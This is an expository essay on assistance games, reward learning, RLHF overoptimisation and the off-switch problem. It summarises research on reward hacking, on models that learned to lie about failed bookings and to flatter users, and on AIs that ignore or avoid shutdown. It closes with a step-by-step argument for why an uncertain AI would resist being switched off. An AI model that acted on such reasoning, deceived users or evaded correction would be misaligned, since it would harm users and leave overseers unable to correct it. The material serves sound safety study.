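The AI learns what each human action means by trying responses and seeing what reward they bring. Whenever the human changes policy, some of that experience becomes out of date, so the human should change policy rarely. The AI has to adapt quickly after each change, so it must give old evidence less weight than new. In the proof, the AI's share of the regret grows with the number of times the human switches policy. If the human and the AI agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the human announce each new policy, the AI doesn't have to rediscover it, and the regret grows only as about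 T^(1/2).

The AI's algorithm is simple and uses only the AI's possible actions and the rewards it receives. The human's algorithm is much more demanding, because the human must plan for both players and limit how often the plan changes. People seem unlikely to follow it without help.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. If an opponent could choose each preference after seeing how the pair had played, the regret could grow in proportion to T. The same assumption excludes cases where the AI's behaviour changes what the human wants.

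### When the AI can influence the answer

An AI that chooses how to gather evidence may also be able to choose which conclusion the evidence supports. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some ways to do this, such as asking particular people, asking when they are tired, or using leading questions. Whether the AI has a reason to do this depends on how it is scored.

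His example is an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. If it doesn't ask which, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will believe the answer and act on it, so the correct value of asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But an agent that judges its future actions by its current, undecided values will expect only 1 from asking, so it won't ask.

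Correcting this mistake leaves another. Suppose the agent already knows that the answer would be "cake", but its values will stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. It can therefore predict that asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question.

Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. The agent's actions must not change the probability that it expects, on average, to assign to any set of values. An answer can still change the agent's mind, but if the agent knows what the answer will be, it must already have taken it into account. The condition must also hold given any other fact. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce would avoid hearing that "the harder one is right", even though hearing this favours neither on average.

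*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops these ideas into two properties. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI's policy can't change the reward function it expects to learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the AI's actions can reveal it but not alter it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

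They tested the properties on a simulated AI that asks its parents whether to become a banker, which earns a reward of 10, or a doctor, which earns 1. The AI adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and it loses 0.1 for each step it takes. The father is nearer, but the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the AI does | Its own score | Correct score | Score if it always used the mother's answer |
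|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and the AI doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the AI knows | Asks the mother anyway | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor, and the AI knows | Takes the banker's money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

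Only the first case is uninfluenceable, and there the AI asks for the right reason, which is that the answer improves its decision. Without asking, it would get a reward of 4.9. The better decision adds 0.5 and the detour subtracts 0.2, for a net gain of 0.3. In the third case the AI already knows what its mother will say, but it walks to her anyway because its reward function won't change until it hears her say it. In the last case it avoids asking so that its reward function won't change.

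### Why a fixed θ removes the incentive

In an assistance game, θ is set before play begins and the AI is scored by the true θ, whatever it comes to believe. It therefore gains nothing by persuading itself that the human wants something easy. If its human model is correct, the learning process is also uninfluenceable, and Bayes' rule automatically satisfies Armstrong's condition because the posterior averaged over all possible answers equals the prior. If the AI pressures the human into saying "staples", it knows that the human would have said so under any θ, so the answer doesn't change its belief.

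This protection depends on the human model. Suppose that the AI can make either 90 staples or 30 paperclips, and again thinks θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 are equally likely. Staples are the easier goal, because the AI can earn 72 if θ = 0.2 but at most 24 if θ = 0.8. It can ask a neutral question, which gets a truthful answer, or a leading one, to which everyone replies "staples". These are the rewards that three different AIs would expect:

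| AI | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the leading question always gets "staples", and ignores the reply | 48 | 45 |
| Thinks that both questions get truthful answers | 48 | 48 |
| Knows that the leading question always gets "staples", but believes the reply | 48 | 72 |

The true values are 48 and 45, so the first AI asks the neutral question. The second AI has an incorrect human model but uses it consistently. It has no incentive to steer the human, though it may do so by accident, for example if the leading question is slightly quicker to ask. The third AI predicts people accurately but learns from them as if they were always sincere, and this mismatch gives it an incentive to steer them. It asks the leading question and expects to earn 72, but earns 45 on average.

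The third kind of error could easily arise. A designer might train one part of a system on large amounts of data to predict people, and write a simple rule for how another part learns from people's answers. As the predictions improved, the system would get better at finding questions that exploit the rule, unless the rule improved too.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, for example to fix a bad rule they notice. They propose that the AI instead learn what people would have said if it had followed some default policy or had never been switched on. The AI can't change that answer by pressuring anyone now, but it has to work out what would have happened, and its designers have to specify in advance what counts as asking a person and getting an answer.

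## What the AI maximises once supervision ends

When the human leaves, the AI can no longer improve its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is then to act as though θ equalled the mean of that belief.

The theorem applies when the reward is linear in θ, like the weighted sum of features in the 2016 navigation experiment. Write Φ(π) for the expected discounted total of each feature that a policy π collects during deployment. If the true parameter is θ, the policy earns Φ(π)ᵀθ. The AI doesn't know θ, so it averages over its belief:

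E[Φ(π)ᵀθ] = Φ(π)ᵀE[θ].

Φ(π) can come outside the average because a given policy collects the same features for every θ. In deployment, the world responds to the AI's actions in the same way whatever the human wants, and the AI can't see its own reward, so nothing it sees depends on θ. The right-hand side is the reward the policy would get from someone whose parameter was exactly E[θ], so the AI's best policy is the one that is best for that person.

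Both conditions are necessary. If the human could still react, the AI could carry on after a smile and stop after a frown, so the features it collected would depend on θ. If the reward isn't linear in θ, the AI should maximise the average of the possible reward functions, which may differ from the reward function at the average θ. For example, suppose an action earns θ², and θ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The action earns 1 in either case, but it would earn nothing at the average θ, which is 0.

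In the office-supplies game, suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The AI knows this rule and starts with a uniform prior over θ. After seeing the human make two staples, it believes θ is uniformly distributed on [0, 1/3), with a mean of 1/6. Acting as though θ = 1/6, it expects a reward of 75 from making 90 staples, 50 from the even split and 15 from making 90 paperclips, so it makes 90 staples.

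Averaging does no harm in this case, because 90 staples is the best output for every θ below 1/3. It can do some harm after (1, 1), when the belief is uniform between 1/3 and 2/3 and the AI makes 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.35 gets a reward of 50 from this but would have got 58.5 from 90 staples.

The mean also leaves out how unsure the AI is. An AI certain that θ = 0.5 makes 50 of each item, and so does one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the learning phase, the second AI would gain 40 from a truthful answer about θ, while the first would gain nothing. In deployment there is nobody to ask, so they behave identically.

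### A vase that nobody mentioned

The losses can be much larger when the learning phase never covered something that matters. Suppose a robot learns to fetch things in a house with no vases. Its prior for the weight on breaking a vase is uniform between −1 and 1. It learns nothing about vases from the human's actions, so its belief is still uniform, with a mean of 0, when deployment begins. The robot then finds a vase in its way, and knocking it over would save time worth 0.05. A robot that maximises mean reward breaks the vase. If the true weight is −0.9, the human loses 0.85 overall.

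This was the right choice given the robot's beliefs. It assigned equal probability to weights of 0.9 and −0.9, so the expected reward from breakage was zero. The mistake is in the prior, since hardly anyone wants their vases broken. A uniform prior between −1 and 0.1 would have a mean of −0.45, and the robot would go round. But a designer who could list everything the learning phase might miss, and set a sensible prior for each item, would have little need for a robot that learns.

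If the robot could find out the true weight first, it would break the vase only when the weight was above −0.05, and its expected reward would rise from 0.05 to about 0.28. Learning the weight would therefore be worth more than four times as much as the time saved.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) looks at the same problem in an AI whose designer has written down a reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered, and her function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that maximises the function as written may drive into the lava.

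Inverse reward design treats writing the function as one more human action, and uses a version of the Boltzmann model to interpret it:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · wᵀφ̃).

Here w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote and w is the list she intended. φ̃ is the average feature total that a robot following w̃ would collect in the training environment. Under the formula, Alice is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by w. Because the training maps contain no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, so every possible value of the lava weight in w explains her choice equally well. The robot becomes more certain about the weights for dirt and grass, but its belief about lava stays as wide as the prior.

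The exact calculation is usually impractical, because the robot has to work out how a robot would behave under every other reward function Alice could have written. It can approximate the calculation by using a random sample of those functions. Alternatively, it can treat Alice as if she had given β demonstrations with the average features φ̃, then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

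Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) point out that this uncertainty would make no difference to a robot that maximised mean reward, so they make the robot risk-averse. It draws a sample of possible weights from its belief and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. If the sample includes weights close to −1 for the vase, the worst score for breaking it is about −0.95, so the robot goes round it and gives up the 0.05.

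Two tests of this used simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the first test, the robot could detect lava but had no guidance about its value. In the second, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot mostly avoided the lava in both tests, and in the second it went to a target that both sensors identified.

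In harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot did about as well as before when the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, but every method did much worse when the designer trained a terrain classifier and attached rewards to its labels. The classifier had not been trained on lava, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. These experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of errors the method assumes.

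The researchers point out that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would pass by a giant pot of gold. The method also can't recover a reward that isn't among the candidates. For instance, if the robot records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighted sum of the three that penalises lava correctly.

Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome scores zero. Suppose the robot's feature records that the vase is intact, instead of recording that it is broken. The weight on an intact vase is again uncertain, between −1 and 1. Leaving the vase alone could score as low as −1, while breaking it is certain to score 0.05, so the cautious robot breaks it. Maximising mean reward gives the same choice under either description. A risk-averse designer therefore has to choose which outcome to use as the zero point. If it is the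 starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. In the experiments, comparing each route with typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps nearly always offered a familiar route.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

The robot encountered lava because the map had changed. An AI can also end up in unfamiliar situations even when the environment stays the same, because the policy that scores highest under a learned reward may do things that nobody did during the learning phase.

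*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten commutes, and the stated reward is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars maximise average speed, they block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so this problem with the reward did not show up in ordinary traffic.

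*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the same failure. A model has three possible outputs, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third only 2 per cent. The learned reward is 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that only the third output has. The learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. The error is hard to notice beforehand because the learned reward has a 0.82 correlation with the true value across the model's normal outputs.

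Training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(learned reward ÷ λ) and rescales the results. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| Optimisation | Share of the rare output | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| λ = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

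The learned reward rises throughout. The true value rises at first, as the model drops its mediocre second output, then falls well below where it started.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of loss. If r is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the original behaviour, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations under that behaviour. The term χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. To calculate it for the three outputs, square each new probability, divide by the old one, add up the results and subtract 1. It becomes very large when something rare becomes common.

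At λ = 0.1, χ² is 0.67, and the true value rises by 0.075, above the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 0.058. At λ = 0.02, χ² is about 36, and the true value falls by 0.27, within the theorem's maximum loss of 0.30. The learned reward is equally accurate in both cases, which differ only in how strongly training optimises it.

The theorem doesn't cover situations that the original behaviour never reaches. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there. In the vase example, a learned reward could be perfect for everything in the first house and still have the wrong sign for vases.

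Laidlaw and colleagues also compared training with and without a penalty for moving away from the original policy. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Original policy | Stated reward, no penalty | Stated reward, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
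| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. With the best penalties, the policies ended up better, although the gain for the pandemic was small compared with what was possible. The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real designer couldn't measure that reward.

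In the glucose task, penalties based on the situations a policy reaches worked much better than penalties based on its individual actions. A policy that gave patients slightly less insulin each time looked very similar to the original when compared action by action, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

In theory, an AI with a correct prior and a correct human model earns the reward it expects, averaged over the possible values of θ. Its belief already allows for the chance that an unusual plan looks good only because the evidence was misleading. Its average reward can fall short of what it expects if its prior or human model is wrong, or if it replaces its belief with the single reward function that best fits the data.

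*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example of the second kind, with four actions. The data contain many comparisons between two of the actions but only one involving a third. That single result can make the best-fitting reward favour the wrong action, and the expected loss from maximising that reward is more than 0.1. Much like the cautious robot, a pessimistic method lowers its estimates for options with little data, and its error shrinks towards zero.

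### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of chatbots commonly use a process that resembles the two-phase game, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe its three steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people chose.
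3. The developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The developer then releases the model. The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry rule, which is the Boltzmann model with β = 1 for a choice between two options. If one response scores 1 higher than another, the rule predicts that people will choose it 73 per cent of the time. The penalty in the third step is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The policy that maximises score minus penalty is the one in the table of three outputs.

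Comparisons therefore serve as the learning phase, and the Bradley–Terry rule is the human model. For the theorem's purposes, supervision ends before release, because in a single round of RLHF the last human evidence comes before the third step begins. The reward model then scores responses in place of people, and those responses become less and less like the ones people compared.

The analogy is also imperfect because a reward model normally gives each response a single score, with no probability distribution around it. If that score were the mean of a sound belief, this wouldn't matter to an AI that maximised expected reward, since it would use only the mean. But where there is no evidence, a belief stays at its prior, while a neural network extrapolates to a score nobody chose. A designer whose Bayesian model has no evidence about vases can still choose its prior about them.

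The people are different too, because they aren't teaching. A rater picks the better of two responses that somebody else selected, usually without knowing what the reward model has already learned. The many raters may also want different things, so there may be no single θ that explains their choices.

Finally, developers often repeat the process. In an extreme case, the coding-tool company Cursor says it turns users' interactions with its current model into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. Each deployment then supplies the evidence for the next learning phase, so the interaction is closer to a continuing game than to one with two phases.

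### Whether more rounds solve the problem

Over-optimisation in RLHF follows the same pattern as the three-output example. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines it as the point where performance by human standards begins to fall while the learned reward keeps rising. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes. It can appear before a model has finished its first pass through the training data.

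Repeating the process should help, because people then compare the kinds of responses the latest model produces. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. This let them measure the "true" reward exactly, but it also meant the feedback contained no human mistakes.

After one round, true reward collapsed once the language model moved far enough from its starting point, and eventually fell below zero, but after four rounds it stayed positive over the same range of distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

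The results depended heavily on how each round was run. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones, and restarting the language model from its original state each round was safest. When training continued from the previous round's language model instead, the model couldn't recover from over-optimising, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. New comparisons corrected the reward model, but they didn't undo the behaviour that the language model had already learned from the old one.

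Wolf and colleagues also tried scoring each response by the lowest score from any round's reward model, which is close to the cautious robot's rule. This helped more with larger reward models, and by the fourth round the results came close to those from combining all the data. So caution can partly make up for missing evidence, at least if the models disagree where the evidence is missing.

### When users supply the reward

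Those simulations assume the feedback is right. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people reward responses that are bad for them. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, then collected ratings of the updated models and trained them again.

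In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In other settings it learned to encourage drug use or theft by users who wanted approval, and to agree with political views however extreme. The starting model had safety training and almost never did most of these things, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

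The harmful behaviour also appeared when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded it. The conversations contained clues about each user, so the model could behave badly only with the few who would approve. A model that encouraged everyone to take drugs would get bad ratings from the other 98 per cent. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect this selective behaviour.

Attempts to prevent it had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but otherwise did little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the first model from lying about the ticket, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

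In assistance-game terms, training counts a thumbs-up as sincere evidence that the response was good, while the model learns other ways to get one. The same mismatch gave the AI a reason to ask leading questions. Paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can use only weaknesses that most raters share.

The main doubt about these results is that other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic, but reply that a small minority of real users reacting this way would be enough to produce the same effect. Evidence from real products supports a milder version of their claim.

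In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the changes had weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

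*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect, with an experiment in which real users talked to one of three versions of a chatbot. Moderate training for "Love" reactions raised their frequency by 9.7 per cent, and aggressive training raised it by 28 per cent. The aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This is far less serious than encouraging theft, but it fits the pattern of stronger optimisation producing behaviour that the designers didn't want.

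More feedback of the same kind may not correct such errors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for signs that the AI might be undermining users' own judgement. Such conversations were a small minority, but users gave those with moderate or severe signs a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses didn't reliably score them lower either. The paper notes that some people may want to defer to an AI, in which case their ratings are accurate evidence about θ. Ratings from people who would later regret deferring are misleading, but a reward model trained only on ratings given at the time can't distinguish the two.

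## Why learning can remove the reason to accept correction

An AI that has learned the wrong goal can keep pursuing it because nobody corrects the AI, because it ignores the correction, or because it has stopped people from correcting it. The two-phase game covers only the first case, so we can't use it to study what the AI would do if its owner returned and told it to stop. An AI will ignore a correction if carrying on still looks best after it has taken the correction into account. It will prevent a correction if it expects to gain more from avoiding the correction than it loses by preventing it. To study ignored or prevented corrections, we need a game in which the human can still step in.

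### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. An AI is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U and has only a probability distribution over it. It has three options:

- Act at once, by disabling its off switch or getting round the human in some other way. This earns U.
- Switch itself off, which earns 0.
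- Defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets the action go ahead, which earns U, or switches the AI off, which earns 0.

The human knows U, and a rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0. Deferring therefore earns U or 0, whichever is larger, and the AI values it at E[max(U, 0)]. An AI that doesn't defer has to choose between acting and stopping before it knows U, so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is

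E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether U is above or below zero. It is again the value of asking a question, which the human answers by vetoing the action or allowing it. The AI has a reason to accept the veto even without any special respect for orders, because its goal is for the human to do well, and a rational human blocks the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

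The gain shrinks as the AI learns. Suppose U has a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so that the AI would act if it couldn't defer:

| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action does harm | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

If consulting the human doesn't reduce the reward, the AI always has some reason to do it. If consulting reduces the reward by 0.01, the AI stops deferring once the standard deviation of its belief falls below about 0.58. This is sensible if the belief is accurate, because harmful actions are then rare and only slightly harmful. But the AI does this calculation with its own belief, so an AI that is wrongly confident will also stop asking.

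Learning θ doesn't always reduce the standard deviation to zero, because U is the value of one particular action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI could know exactly what the human wants and still not know something the human knows, such as why a plan would be disastrous. The AI would then still have a reason to defer.

The AI also gains from deferring only if the human's decision is connected to U. If the off switch were triggered at random, so that the action went ahead with a fixed probability p, deferring would be worth p × E[U]. That is never more than the AI could get by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

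### When the human makes mistakes

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor completely random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which the human allows an action of value U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βU)), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If the AI's estimate of U has a mean and standard deviation of 1, its gain from deferring falls from 0.083 with a perfect human to about 0.068 with β = 5. With β = 1 the gain is −0.125, so the AI does better by acting at once. Deferring to an error-prone human can still be worthwhile if the AI is less sure of U. With a standard deviation of 2 and β = 1, the gain is about 0.21.

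For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules what the AI would have done alone. In the example with a loss of 0.125, the first term is 0.178 and the second is 0.303. Learning reduces σ, so it shrinks the term that favours deferring.

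This is an argument that the AI will prevent correction, because acting at once means bypassing the switch. However, the game has no penalty for bypassing it. If disabling the switch reduced the AI's reward by more than 0.125, the AI in this example would leave it alone.

Preventing correction can also be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

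*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of human error removes an assistant's reason to ask before acting. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But if there is a fixed probability above about 1.2 per cent that Rob gets the wrong answer, perhaps because he mishears her or because she isn't honest with herself about what she wants, asking is worth less than booking at once.

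With the normal distributions in the table, the AI stops deferring if it expects more than a certain share of answers to be wrong. That share is 22 per cent at a standard deviation of 2, about 7 per cent at 1, 0.4 per cent at 0.5 and about one in 560,000 at 0.25.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. In the hotel example, deferring means doing whatever Alice says, whereas learning means hearing her answer and then choosing. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong, Rob loses nothing by listening. But after hearing "no", he would put the chance that she wants the hotel at about 16 per cent and expect to gain 2.8 by booking it, so he would book it anyway.

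A human who makes no mistakes may still know less than the AI. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work in which Garber and colleagues extend the off-switch game to players with private information and find that even an aligned AI may resist being switched off. For example, an AI that knows a plan is safe but can't prove it may expect a sensible human to stop it.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, since an AI that is too certain may not let an irrational human switch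 it off, while one that is too uncertain asks too often to be worth having.

### A slip that the AI can't unlearn

Uncertainty about θ gives the AI a reason to consult the human only if the answer could change what it does. Suppose the AI in the office-supplies game knows that the human makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3. After the human chooses (0, 2), the AI considers every value in [0, 1/3) equally likely. But making 90 staples is best for all of those values, so the AI gains nothing by asking.

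Now suppose that the (0, 2) was a slip and θ is really 0.8. The AI makes 90 staples, which gives the human a reward of 18 instead of the 72 they would have got from 90 paperclips. Unlike the human in the block example, who had no clear signal to give a literal AI, this human can say exactly what they want, but the AI still won't believe them. It has given θ = 0.8 a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If the AI expects occasional noise in what people say, it will treat the human's protest as noise. If it expects none, the protest has zero probability under every value of θ it still considers possible, so Bayes' rule is undefined.

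The AI could have avoided this by allowing for slips from the start. Suppose it assumes that the human follows the rule 97 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three outputs at random. After (0, 2), it assigns a 98 per cent probability to θ being below 1/3 and 1 per cent to θ being above 2/3. If the human then makes two paperclips, the AI considers high and low values equally likely and switches to the even split. If the human makes two paperclips a second time, the AI becomes 99 per cent sure that θ is high and makes 90 paperclips.

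That AI will accept a correction, but it has little reason to look for one. Before it acts, seeing the human make one more choice would add only about 0.1 to its expected reward of 74. It would therefore not wait for that choice if waiting meant even a slight delay, and if it then acts alone, it never receives the correction.

### Errors in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at mistakes by the programmer rather than slips by the human. In his games, the human recommends actions and the AI decides whether to follow the recommendations. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe alternative earns 1.

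The AI knows the form of the reward and has to learn θ. But there is a 10 per cent chance, which the AI doesn't know about, that its code contains a sign error that makes it believe the risky action earns 2 + 52θ. It would then expect that action to earn either 2 or 54, both better than the safe alternative, so it would take the risky action whatever it learned about θ.

In 5 per cent of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These games lower the average by 2.5. Since no other game can earn more than 2, the average is negative however well the human gives advice. Carey then adds an off switch and changes the game step by step:

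| Version of the game | What the faulty AI does if θ = 1 | Can the human earn more than 0 on average? |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Takes the risky action | No |
| An off switch that the AI can ignore | Ignores the order to shut down | No |
| Programmers hard-code the AI to obey the switch | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the AI can avoid the situation where the switch works | Avoids it | No |
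| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working AI | No, exactly 0 |
| Shutting down earns what the AI expected from continuing, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| As above, but avoiding the switch earns a little | Avoids the switch | No |

An AI that ignores the switch receives the correction but sees no reason to follow it, while one that finds a way round the switch prevents the correction. The last two versions differ only in whether avoiding the switch has a small drawback or a small benefit. Carey thinks a benefit is just as realistic, since the AI might find another use for the switch's parts.

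His examples don't contradict the theorem about rational humans, which assumes that the AI's belief about U is correct. The faulty AI gives zero probability to every reward function under which the risky action does harm, so it has to treat the shutdown order as a mistake. If it had given the correct reward function a probability of 10 per cent, and expected the person to give the wrong order 1 per cent of the time, the order would have made it about 92 per cent sure that continuing was harmful, and it would have shut down.

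A sign error is an extreme case, and Carey chose numbers that make it cause a large loss. But he argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar problems, and that a practical system will need many approximations, any of which could leave out something important. An off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so he thinks it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of errors.

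Checking the AI's model against behaviour may not reveal the error either. Under one earlier proposal, the AI obeys for a while, then acts for itself only if its model has predicted the human's actions well. Carey describes an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, the AI scores its predictions as perfect, so it takes over and chooses the bad one every time.

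### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of such a source as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are informative.

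Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into a general objection to using uncertainty about goals to make an AI accept shutdown. The argument begins by granting the case for deference:

1. The AI considers three possible utility functions, which score outcomes much as a reward function does, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is nearly best for all three.
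2. It believes that humans know which one is right and would pursue it fairly well without the AI's help.
3. It starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that it chose wrongly, which leaves two candidates at even odds.
4. Shutting down now looks better than guessing between them, because the humans will go on to pursue the right one.
5. However, the AI could also avoid being shut down, keep gathering evidence until it knows which is right, and then pursue that one itself.
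6. If the AI is better than humans at getting results, this is better than shutting down.
7. The AI can work this out in advance, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

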